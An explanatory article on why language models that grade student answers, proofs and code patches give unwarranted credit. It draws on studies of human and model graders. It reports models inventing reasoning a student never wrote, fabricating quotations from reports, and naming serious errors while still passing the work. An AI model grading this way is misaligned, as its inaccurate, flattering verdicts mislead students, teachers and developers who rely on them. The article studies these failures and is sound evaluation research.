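# Benefit of the doubt and sycophancy in language models that grade other people's work

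## What it means for a grader to give the benefit of the doubt

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now mark students' answers, score other models' outputs and check computer code before anyone uses it. A *model grader* is a language model in any of these roles. The *author* is the person or model whose work the grader assesses, and the *requester* is the person or program that asks for the verdict. The author and requester may be the same, as when a student pastes their own essay into a chatbot and asks what mark it deserves.

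A grader gives the *benefit of the doubt* when it resolves a gap or ambiguity in the author's favour without support from the work. Education researchers studied this habit in human teachers long before language models graded anything. They treat it as a question of who carries the burden of proof, that is, whether the author must show understanding or the grader must show that it is missing.

### Where models assess work

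The most familiar use of language model graders is marking students' work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that five recent models gave to physics exam answers, essays and plots with those given by human examiners. Regulators restrict this use. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole means of awarding marks, and the European Union's AI Act puts systems that evaluate learning outcomes in its "high-risk" category.

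Models also judge what other models have written. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), though some, including Yeadon and colleagues, also use the term for marking students' work. Developers rely on these judges because testing a new model can produce far more answers than people have time to read.

Finally, a model may check an agent's work before someone accepts it. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, returns a *patch*, a set of changes to existing code, often with a confident summary. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gives a reviewing model the original request, the patch and evidence from the agent's run, and the reviewer must answer accept, reject or uncertain. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a similar arrangement in a 2026 engineering post. An evaluator agent clicks through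 a finished application as a user would, and fails the work if it scores below a fixed threshold on any criterion. The engineer who built it found the evaluator "inclined to be generous towards LLM-generated outputs", even though a separate agent had done the work.

Doubt means something different in grading a student's answer than in reviewing a patch. The grader uses the answer to infer what the student understands, which it cannot see, whereas the reviewer is judging the patch itself and can often resolve a doubt by running it.

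### The burden of proof in physics marking

Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, interviewed 30 physics faculty in Minnesota about how they would score student solutions to a single exam problem. In the problem, a stone weighing 18 newtons whirls on a string in a vertical circle of radius 65 centimetres. The person holding the string lets go when the stone is moving straight up, and it must rise to 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. Students had to find how hard the person must pull when the stone passes the lowest point. Conservation of energy gives the speed there, v² = 2gh. The pull must support the stone's weight and bend its path into a circle, so F = W + mv²/r = 1,292 newtons.

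Two of the solutions created the conflict that the researchers wanted to study. One student explained the reasoning in detail and made two mistakes that cancelled out, so the final number was right. The other reached the same number in a few lines of equations with no explanation. Every equation in the bare solution also appeared in the explained one, with trivial changes at most, so the second student could have made the same mistakes without showing them. Twelve instructors scored the explained solution higher, 13 scored the bare one higher and five scored them equally.

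The researchers then analysed the interviews of six instructors. Five of them said they wanted to see reasoning, because it shows whether a student understands. All six were reluctant to take points from a solution that might be correct. Five also assumed the student had reasoned correctly even where the reasoning was not written down. One, who gave the bare solution ten out of ten, said the student "had in mind exactly what I had in mind".

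Henderson and colleagues explained the scores by where each instructor placed the burden of proof. If the burden is on the instructor, they deduct points only for explicit evidence that the student used incorrect knowledge or procedures. If it is on the student, the instructor gives points only for explicit evidence of correct knowledge or procedures. The two rules give different results only where the work contains no clear evidence either way. Five of the six instructors placed the burden on themselves. The sixth gave the bare solution 4 and the explained one 5.5.

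These instructors probably did care about reasoning, judging by later studies of graduate teaching assistants, who do much of the marking at large American universities. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2016), almost all of 43 assistants said that grading should help students learn from their mistakes, but when they graded, most of their considerations were about correctness. The paper also cites a rule from Docktor and Heller, who designed a rubric (a written list of what earns marks) for physics problems. Under this rule, graders consider only what is written and do not assume that missing or unclear thinking is correct.

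Even with a rubric of this kind, graders credited a solution for reasoning it did not state explicitly. In *Physics graduate teaching assistants' beliefs about a grading rubric*, Yerushalmi, Sayer and colleagues (2017) gave 15 new assistants the same two solutions and a rubric that awarded points for stating and justifying physical principles. The assistants gave the bare solution an average of 7.1 out of 10 without the rubric and 6.1 with it, while the researchers, using the same rubric, gave it 4.0. Much of the difference between the assistants and the researchers came from the points for explanation. 73% of the assistants credited the bare solution with invoking useful principles and 60% with justifying them, though it did neither explicitly. After a semester of training and teaching, the assistants graded it again without the rubric and gave it an average of 7.7.

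In interviews, some assistants defended these marks. One gave a bare quiz answer full marks, reasoning that the student was not cheating, so must know the answer, and had perhaps done part of the work in his head under stress. Another had usually written short solutions too, and felt able to tell what students meant by similar answers.

The burden of proof can also change with the course, even for the same grader. Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2017), in *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading*, found that teaching assistants expected and rewarded reasoning more often in quantum mechanics than in introductory physics. This may be partly because they did not consider how hard introductory problems are for beginners.

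Chemistry instructors differ in a similar way. Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) watched 29 of them grade exam answers and distinguished an "inferential" stance, which goes beyond what the student wrote, from a "literal" one. Among experienced graders, those who took the inferential stance gave marks about 11 percentage points higher; among first-year graduate instructors, there was no significant difference. One literal grader would "almost bet" that the student could give the right answer if asked, but withheld the points because there was no evidence of it on the page. These results are correlational, and inferential graders may also have been more lenient in other ways.

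### Four routes to a mark that is too high

*Leniency* means giving higher marks on average than expert human graders do, and *severity* means giving lower ones. Giving the benefit of the doubt is only one cause of leniency.

A grader may have a generous overall standard, which raises the marks of complete and incomplete work alike. Model graders differ widely in how generous they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays, including 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On the practice essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most generous models were 219 points apart on average. Yet all the models' correlations with human marks fell between .47 and .56, so a developer who looked only at correlation would have thought the models nearly interchangeable. A standard that is only too high or too low is the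 easiest fault to correct, because someone can compare the model's marks with human marks on a few dozen essays and shift the scale.

Settling gaps in the author's favour raises marks only for work that has gaps. The teaching assistants in the rubric study seem to have done this and also been generous in general. They scored the explained solution about 1.5 points higher than the researchers did and the unexplained one about 2 points higher, which suggests that missing explanation accounts for only part of the extra marks.

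*Sycophancy* is making a verdict less accurate by shifting it toward what a person wants to hear. A grader can therefore be sycophantic only if it has some sign of what a person wants. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it, including giving the model a description of the user and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. The paper notes that the "Are you sure?" test cannot distinguish sycophancy from unstable answers. None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. For grading, the most direct test is to keep the work the same and change only what the grader is told about the person who produced it. A grader can still fill the gaps in an anonymous answer generously without responding to anyone in particular.

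The remaining reason a grader might pass bad work is that it missed the error, in which case it had no doubt to resolve. Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is no faulty line to notice. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, a small reviewing model that saw only the patch accepted all nine patches with a target omission. But *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined 290 reviews in which Claude models had accepted a wrong patch, and in 163 of them the reviewer named a specific functional concern and passed the patch anyway. It raised no concern in 106 and only hedged in the other 21. Language models sorted the reviews and no person checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, failure to see the error probably doesn't explain most of these passes.

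Graders can depart from an expert's marks in different ways and still have the same average. Suppose an expert's marks for ten answers average 5 out of 10, and four graders all average 6. The first adds one point to every answer. The second adds two points to each of five answers that skip steps. The third adds two points to each of five answers whose writers mentioned how badly they needed to pass. The fourth overlooks a serious error in two answers and gives each of them five points too many.

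A grader's average can also look right when the individual marks are wrong. A grader who has a harsh standard but fills every gap in the writer's favour may match the expert's mean exactly. Yeadon and colleagues give an extreme example in which five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who awards those marks in reverse order produces the same mean and spread. Similarly, when they showed the models sample essays with marks attached, the models' average moved close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays bore almost no relation to the human ranking.

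An experimenter can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time, such as by deleting a justification from an otherwise identical answer, changing the stated author, or asking the grader to list the errors before giving a mark.

### Two rates instead of one average

Where the verdict is pass or fail, two rates give a better picture than an average. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct work that the grader passes. The *true negative rate* is the share of wrong work that it fails. Shen and colleagues' study provides real counts. Their reviewers examined 90 patches to Django, a widely used web framework, that coding agents had written. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. These are the verdicts of Claude Opus 5.5 at its medium effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers:

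| | Correct patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passed | 33 | 26 |
| Reviewer failed | 2 | 29 |
| Total | 35 | 55 |

The true positive rate is 33/35, or 94%, and the true negative rate is 29/55, or 53%. The reviewer almost never blocked good work but let through nearly half of the bad. Its overall accuracy of 62/90, or 69%, hides that imbalance. Accuracy also depends on how much of the work is correct. A grader that passes everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero, yet it is 90% accurate on a batch in which nine out of ten patches are correct.

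The two rates show in which direction a grader errs but not why, because the true negative rate falls whether the grader misses an error or forgives it. They also depend on who decides what counts as wrong. Shen and colleagues used a model to check the tests, and it classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing on behaviour that the original request did not require. Opus at medium effort passed 17 of those 32, but only one of the six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement. Six is a very small sample, but the results are consistent with a reviewer that is generous mainly where the request leaves room for doubt. In some of those cases, passing the patch may have been right.

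### When generosity is legitimate

Some marking that looks generous follows the evidence closely. Partial credit is the clearest example, because it rewards correct steps even when the answer as a whole fails. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes models that were too strict by default and sometimes penalised partly correct reasoning more heavily than human graders did. Telling the models to award partial credit liberally brought their marks substantially closer to the human graders' marks.

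A grader can also use the conventions of a course to fill gaps in a proof. Accepting a step that everyone in the course takes for granted means reading the proof as the student had reason to expect. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model marked students down for skipping logical steps that their course allowed them to skip. It agreed with graduate assistants on the quality of solutions 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time.

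Practice exercises are less clear-cut. No decision depends on the mark, so a generous one does little direct harm if a comment points out what is missing. Students, however, learn from their marks what a teacher wants. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2004 that full marks for bare answers, combined with deductions for mistakes that only an explanation reveals, teach students that explaining is dangerous. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2018), in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*, describe one assistant who was stricter with practice work, giving the bare solution 8 as homework, where students have time to write out their steps, and 10 as a quiz answer. There is some sense in that, since a missing explanation is weaker evidence of ignorance when time is short, but giving full marks still assumes an understanding that the student hasn't shown.

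The case for generosity is weakest when other people will rely on the verdict, as they do with an exam grade or a patch about to go into a shared program. Those people are harmed when work is wrongly passed, and they usually cannot see that the grader had a doubt. A code reviewer can often resolve the doubt by running a test, and a reviewer allowed to answer "uncertain" can refer it to someone else.

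## How missing reasoning gets credit

A model grader, like most of the instructors whose interviews Henderson and colleagues analysed, can credit a student with reasoning that is missing from the page. It usually explains its mark in writing, which most human markers don't do, so a reader can check whether the reasoning it credits is in the answer.

### From a gap to a mark

Suppose a student skips a step that the rubric rewards. The grading model reads the answer together with the question and the rubric, and it can reconstruct the full argument from the rubric and its training. Because the student's fragment fits that argument, the model treats it as an abbreviation and fills in the missing step. It then compares this completed version with the rubric and finds every item. In its justification, it writes that the student "recognises" one thing and "explains" another, including the step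 that the model supplied.

The science in such a justification may be correct, which makes the error hard to spot. A teacher skimming it sees a sound argument and a matching mark, and must reread the student's answer to discover that it contains only part of that argument.

This account relies on the justifications that grading models write, which are not a reliable record of how they reached their marks. A model may choose a generous mark first and then fill in the missing reasoning to justify it. Either way, the student gets credit for a step that the grader supplied.

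### Two slides of equal height

In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark students' answers to a question about a water park. Students had to compare swimmers' speeds at the bottom of two frictionless slides that drop through the same height. One slide is straight, and the other drops quickly and then levels out.

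They are equal. Without friction, gravity is the only force that does work on the swimmer, so total mechanical energy stays the same. The potential energy lost on the way down, mgh, becomes kinetic energy, ½mv². Setting the two equal gives v = √(2gh), so the speed doesn't depend on the swimmer's mass or the shape of the slide.

The rubric has three items, each scored zero or one. The student must name conservation of energy, say why it holds here (for instance, because there is no friction), and say that potential energy becomes kinetic energy. Equivalent statements about work also earn the first and third points.

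A strict grader would give the invented answer "The speeds are the same because of energy" 0 out of 3. It names a topic but doesn't state that energy is conserved, explain why it would be, or mention potential and kinetic energy. A reasonable grader might give 1 mark for the first item, since "because of energy" could be a clumsy name for conservation of energy.

A generous grader gives 3 out of 3 and justifies the score in four sentences. The table pairs each sentence with the words in the answer that support it.

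| Sentence in the justification | Supporting words in the answer | Where the rest came from |
|---|---|---|
| The student correctly concludes that the speeds are equal. | "The speeds are the same" | Nothing added |
| They recognise that mechanical energy is conserved. | "energy" | The grader added conservation |
| They understand that gravity alone does work, because the slides are frictionless. | None | The question and the grader's own knowledge |
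| They explain that the same potential energy becomes the same kinetic energy on both slides. | None | The grader's own knowledge and the rubric |

The only fully supported sentence earns no marks, because the rubric gives marks for the explanation, not the conclusion. Only one word supports the second sentence. The last two, which account for two of the three marks, have no quotation to support them.

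The student may well have had the whole argument in mind. They may also have guessed from the three possible answers (faster, slower or the same) and added "because of energy" since the class was studying energy that week. The answer fits both explanations equally well, and the generous grader has assumed the first without evidence.

Some of the generosity can come from the rubric. Chen and Wan's wording gives the second item to a student who "mentioned" that the slide is frictionless, but the word "frictionless" appears in the question. A student could copy it without knowing why friction matters, and a grader that awarded the point would be following instructions. With no sample answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders in 70% to 80% of cases, at least as often as the two human graders agreed with each other. To reach this agreement, Chen and Wan had to expand the rubric items with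 explanations that targeted the model's early mistakes, and take the most common result of five runs.

### Words in place of reasoning

Early evidence that models reward the right vocabulary comes from Mixtral, an open model from 2023 that newer ones have long since overtaken. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) gave it 12 science questions for middle school students and asked it to write the rules it would use to mark each one. They scored how closely its rules matched those of human experts, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

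With the experts' rules for the other 11 questions as examples, Mixtral wrote rules that scored 0.66. Adding up to five marked student answers lowered the score to 0.35. Many of the new rules left out the reasoning an answer needed. For a question about how heating changes the movement of water molecules, one rule required only that the student show the molecules before and after heating, so a student who wrongly wrote that they slow down as water warms would satisfy it.

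Wu and colleagues call these rules shortcuts, and explain why a model might adopt them. Students who mention the key terms usually explain the process correctly too, so the terms predict the mark. A few marked answers without reasons don't show whether the marker was rewarding the terms or the explanation. The difference matters only for students with a gap in their understanding, who use the terms but lack the reasoning.

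In a University of Georgia article about the study, corresponding author Xiaoming Zhai called a related tendency "over-inferring". For example, when a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model infers that the student understands that the particles move faster. Zhai pointed out that a human reader cannot tell from such an answer whether the student knows this.

Mixtral was a poor grader in other ways, so these results may not carry over to current models. It gave the right mark about 35% of the time without any rules and 50% with the experts' rules, while random guessing would be right a third of the time on questions with three possible levels. It was also unusually generous. In *SciEx* (2024), a test of models on science exams, Mixtral gave full marks to 67.6% of answers when it had no examples or reference solution, and fewer than one in five of those full marks were deserved.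 Llama 3 gave full marks to 19.1% of answers and GPT-4V to 15.1%.

A more recent report describes a model that credited students with things they hadn't written. Carlos Fenollosa, who teaches artificial intelligence at the university UPC, tried using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help mark 24 project reports. In *AI favors texts written by other AIs*, Fenollosa (2025) recalls that when he asked what an assessment was based on, the model gave replies to the effect that the students had not literally written the point, but "I inferred it from their abstract, which was very well written". It also made up quotations from the reports, so any quotations in a model's justification need checking against the work.

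This is one teacher's blog post about a small class, and Fenollosa himself presents it as a hypothesis to test. The model's explanation of its own marking may be no more reliable than its quotations. Still, the reply describes gap-filling quite exactly. By that account, the grader found the point missing but gave credit because the polished abstract suggested that the students must have known it.

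### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

A rubric makes some graders more likely to credit missing reasoning, even though it lists what they should look for. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each designed to lose particular points under the official-style marking scheme. This produced 48 proofs, which experts marked from 0 to 7. Two experts working independently came within one point of each other on 85% of the proofs.

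The graders marked the proofs under two conditions. In the "blind" condition they saw only the problem and the proof. In the "full" condition they also saw a correct solution and the marking scheme. On average the extra information helped, as one would expect. It raised agreement with the experts by 0.06 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But three graders did worse with it:

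| Grader | Average error, blind (points out of 7) | Average error, full | Kappa, blind | Kappa, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 | 0.175 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.455 | 0.421 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 0.372 | 0.282 |

Ospanov and colleagues call these three their smaller models, but they attribute the problem to weak reasoning across a whole proof rather than to size. The models' ranking of the proofs did not get worse in the same way. Kendall's tau, which measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the work, rose slightly for all three. The added material seems to have made their grading worse mainly by raising the marks of bad proofs.

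In one case, GPT-5 Mini graded a proof that the experts had given 1 point. Without a solution or marking scheme, it gave the proof an average of 2.94 points and marked a key inequality as "asserted without clear derivation". When given a correct solution and the marking scheme, it marked the same inequality as "clear and valid" and gave the proof 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts, although the derivation was still missing.

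Kimi-K2.5 behaved similarly with a geometry proof that the experts had scored 2. The scheme gave marks for proving that a certain point was the centre of a circle. In the blind condition, the model had listed the steps leading to that claim as unproved or false. In the full condition, it awarded the marks on the grounds that the student had proved the claim, and it again gave 7 every time. These are among six cases that the researchers picked because they had the largest gap between conditions, so they don't show how common the failure is.

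Ospanov and colleagues attribute the failure to how a marking scheme divides up a proof. Each item describes a piece of the correct argument, such as defining a graph or applying Hall's theorem (a standard result about matching people to things they will accept). A student who chooses the right theorem but misuses it will write many of the same words, and a weak grader sees the theorem's name and gives the points. It also grades each item separately, so a false definition at the start loses only the points for the definition, even though the later steps depend on it. Without a scheme, the grader has to give the whole proof a single mark, which makes a fatal flaw harder to ignore.

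This explanation fits the written justifications well, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The full condition added both the marking scheme and the correct solution, so either could have caused the inflation. The correct solution is the more obvious source of missing steps. The planted errors included false statements as well as skipped justifications, so the results cover more than gap-filling.

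Ospanov and colleagues report that three stronger graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took off points for an early error and for the later items that relied on it, even though they know more mathematics and could fill more gaps. DeepSeek's marks in the full condition were on average about 0.6 points too low. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception and, given the same material, marked the proofs about 1.4 points too high on average and those that deserved zero about 2.6 points too high. In one proof, it took off points for a broken definition but gave full credit to two later steps built on that definition. Its 16 attempts agreed with each other on 38 of the 48 proofs, so taking the most common mark did not correct its high marks.

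A marking scheme can explicitly rule out both habits. *PACE* (2026) grades proofs claim by claim and gives a claim the top grade only where "the reviewer need not supply a missing argument". A claim that makes valid progress but leaves a necessary step unproved gets half that grade. The scheme also records which claims depend on which, so a claim cannot get full credit if a prerequisite is missing.

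### When nothing is written

A grader can also pass incomplete work without filling in the gaps, if its instructions tell it only to look for mistakes. Suppose a grader must fail any answer that makes false claims about a particular medicine, and a chatbot answers with a paragraph about a different one. The grader can notice that the answer misses the question but still pass it, as instructed, because it makes no claims about the right medicine. An extra rule would fix this case, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate the omission.

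Asking a judge directly whether anything is missing works less well than one might hope. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check medical notes drafted by software that listens to consultations. Published audits find that the software's most common error is leaving something out. The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted fault. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained a fact that had been added or altered. They tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT-family model with no reasoning before the answer.

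The judges scored the faulty note below the same note without the fault 79% to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, counting each tie as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The judges did little better when they graded notes one at a time, as they would in a clinic. Two versions of the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the note was both accurate and complete. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the notes without one.

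Fox and colleagues suggest that a question like "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing concrete to check. The best of the eight judges also did worse when traces of the missing fact remained. It identified the faulty note 69% of the time when the fact was completely gone, 61% when a fragment remained, and 53% when the note restated the fact elsewhere. This looks a little like gap-filling, with the judge treating a hint of the fact as if the fact were recorded. But a note that restates the fact elsewhere is less deficient, so some of the judge's tolerance was reasonable.

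The weakness also appears outside medicine and in more than one company's models. A Gemini-family judge showed the same difference between additions and omissions, although one version caught about a fifth of the faulty notes with few false alarms. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models often failed to identify deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. It tested plain deletions, and the paper describes omitted reasoning steps in rubric-based grading as a subtler problem that it does not cover.

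Reviewers, whether models or people, also face a logical limit. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) considers a reviewer that can check perfectly whether any given item belongs in a set, but can only check items it can name. This reviewer can point out a wrong item, but it can't certify that nothing is missing unless it can check every possible item or has a separate guarantee that the list is complete. It may still notice an omission if it thinks of the missing item.

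A rubric helps because it names the items to look for in advance. In Fox and colleagues' study, the methods that improved detection first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even the better method caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. Model graders in education often do report what is missing. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares model feedback with that of university instructors. It describes the models' comments as a "coverage checklist" of what the student did or didn't mention, which explained little about what the student had misunderstood.

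Some graders penalise gaps severely. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, the default instructions led the model to penalise missing justifications and unsupported claims. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that, after a mislabelled point in a geometry proof, treated every later statement about angles and lines as unjustified, where human graders would have given high partial credit. So a model that can fill gaps doesn't always do it, and the instructions have a large influence.

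### Partly correct short answers

Gap-filling should matter most for partly right answers, since a complete answer has no gaps and an empty one gives the grader little to build on. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) examined how scoring accuracy changes with answer quality. They used 304 answers that 152 Israeli high-school students gave to two biology questions, one on how carbon monoxide from smoking makes exercise harder and the other on how anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, does the same.

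A full answer explains that less oxygen reaches the cells, so they release less energy, so the muscles cannot work as hard. The rubric split this explanation into ten categories, each marked present or absent, including a change in the rate or amount of energy production. A student who goes straight from "less oxygen" to "gets tired" has left out that step, which any biologist can fill in.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 judged each category separately, with ten marked examples to guide them, and the researchers took the majority of three runs. The table shows the average number of categories, out of ten, that each grader marked differently from the expert. For answers with four to seven correct categories, it gives the range of the averages at those four levels.

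| Question and number of categories the expert credited | Second human expert | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Smoking, 4 to 7 | 0.12–0.45 | 2.25–2.96 | 1.22–1.61 |
| Smoking, 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Anaemia, 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 5.57 |
| Anaemia, 4 to 7 | 0.11–0.50 | 2.33–2.61 | 3.50–4.25 |
| Anaemia, 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers but got roughly a quarter of the categories wrong on middling ones. The second human expert did not have this problem, so the middling answers were possible to mark. The older GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and it got worse with fewer examples. A much smaller model trained on 669 marked student responses did better, differing from the expert by at most 1.5 categories on middling answers.

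The study doesn't report whether the models gave too much credit or too little, so it doesn't show that gap-filling caused the fall in the middle. We can tell the direction at the two ends, though, because a grader can only add credit to an answer worth 0 and only withhold it from an answer worth 10. GPT-5.2 gave worthless answers about one category too many and withheld almost nothing from perfect ones, which suggests mild generosity. Claude was erratic. On the anaemia question, it gave an average of more than five categories to answers that had earned none, but withheld two from complete answers. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

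Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting a model mark the answers it places at the top and bottom of the scale and sending those it places in the middle to a person. That would catch many of the errors, but it depends on the model placing middling answers in the middle. If the model fills in an answer's missing links, it will treat the answer as complete and no person will check it.

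## Naming an error and passing the work anyway

A grader that fills in a missing step usually then treats the answer as complete. But a grader can also describe a flaw correctly in its written critique and still pass the work. Shen and colleagues' code reviewers did this in more than half of the reviews in which they accepted a wrong patch. Anyone who sees only the verdict won't know that the grader found a problem.

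### A major error and 11 marks out of 14

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark 224 mathematics exam answers written by high-school students. Each model was prompted to work through the student's steps and identify which were right and which were wrong before giving a score. In one problem, worth 14 marks, students had to simplify a trigonometric function, find its value at zero, its period and the intervals where it increases, and prove an inequality about it. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 marks, while the expert gave it 2.

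Gemini was applying "error carried forward", a common marking convention that deducts marks for a mistake only once and gives credit for later steps that follow from it. Doubling the term changes neither its value at zero nor its period, so Gemini gave full credit for those two parts. It gave partial credit for the rest, although it identified the function's correct minimum as a coincidence. Under the expert's rubric, the mistake invalidated the work on increasing intervals and the proof of the inequality. The convention is generally reasonable, but this exam did not use it here.

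### From a list of flaws to a verdict

Two graders can find the same flaws in a piece of work and reach different verdicts, because each still has to decide how serious the flaws are, combine them into a mark, and compare that mark with the pass mark.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. They attributed 26 of these disagreements, the largest group, to how heavily to penalise mistakes such as the wrong sine term, 20 to gaps in logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation.

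One of the logical gaps was in a student's answer to a problem about a sequence that starts with t, where each later term is one more than three times the sum of all the terms before it. The task was to find the t that makes the sequence geometric, so that each term is the same multiple of the previous one. The student checked only the first three terms and concluded that t = 1. That value is correct, but three terms cannot show that the pattern continues. The missing step is to subtract aₙ = 3Sₙ₋₁ + 1 from aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1, where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms. This gives aₙ₊₁ − aₙ = 3aₙ, so each term from the third onwards is four times the one before. With t = 1, the second term is also four times the first.

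Gemini took off one mark out of seven for the student's failure to verify the general case. In the second half of the problem, it took off three out of seven for leaving out the first term of a sum and miscounting the rest. Its total was 10 out of 14, twice the expert's 5.

Ordinary disagreement between markers does not explain gaps this large. When a second evaluator re-marked 50 of the answers with the same rubric, the two human marks always differed by less than two points, while Gemini differed from the expert by at least two points on 28.7% of answers. Leniency toward errors it had named does not explain all of the overmarking, because Gemini named the key error in only two of the four overmarked answers that Mao and colleagues describe in detail. In one of the other two, it gave full marks by assuming that the student had done algebra that was not on the page.

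Human experts can also disagree about how serious an error is, sometimes by more than the models do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that did not cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the omission and gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. One human examiner gave it 1 for omitting the decisive provision. Another gave it 7, considering the provision implicit, and a third gave it 8. It is hard to say whether the models were too generous without an agreed penalty for the omission.

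The way a grader combines its scores can also let work pass despite an error the grader has found. Suppose an application scores 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 on four criteria, and the 2 is for a main feature that doesn't work. The average is 7.25, so the application passes if the pass mark is 7. It would fail under a rule that requires at least 7 on every criterion. Averaging is especially unsuitable for mathematical proofs, since one false step can invalidate the conclusion even if all the others are correct.

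A model grader may not combine its criterion scores into an overall verdict in any consistent way. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that uses regression to predict a judge's overall verdicts from its criterion scores. The result, R², is the share of the variation in the verdicts that those scores explain. Earlier work cited in the paper found values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

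A high R² would not prove that the criterion scores produced the verdict, because an overall impression could determine both. *Beyond Score Accuracy* found signs of this in three models that marked work from a software engineering course. Their scores on separate parts of the rubric largely reflected a single underlying judgment. Their feedback was also positive whatever the quality of the answer, so its tone was a poor guide to the mark.

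Graders differ in how good an answer must be to pass. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 10 reasoning models on classifying 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. These choices rarely affected overall accuracy, but accuracy can stay the same even when a grader passes more inaccurate answers and rejects fewer accurate ones.

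### Seven judges and 1,300 university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., ICML 2026) is the largest comparison of these judgments with those of experts in university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, in ten subjects ranging from differential equations to graph theory, and produced more than 1,300 proofs. A team of 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled any disagreement.

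The experts and the judges used the same six marks:

| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | Correct, apart from one small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | Nearly correct, with one small, isolated error |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or one medium-sized mistake that affects other steps |
| 0.25 | Severe failure, such as a large early mistake that invalidates the rest |
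| 0 | Completely wrong, missing or about something else |

A proof needed a score of at least 0.9 to pass, and this threshold separated oversights from errors. A judge could therefore describe a flaw accurately and still pass the proof by treating the flaw as an oversight.

Seven judge models marked the proofs from all five solvers using two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed steps that a specialist would consider trivial. The course-specific rubric reflected what students would have learned and penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. The human experts used only the expert rubric.

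With that rubric, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. The experts gave an average score of 0.795, compared with 0.901 from Maverick, 0.878 from Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.855 from Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.830 from GPT-5.2 Pro.

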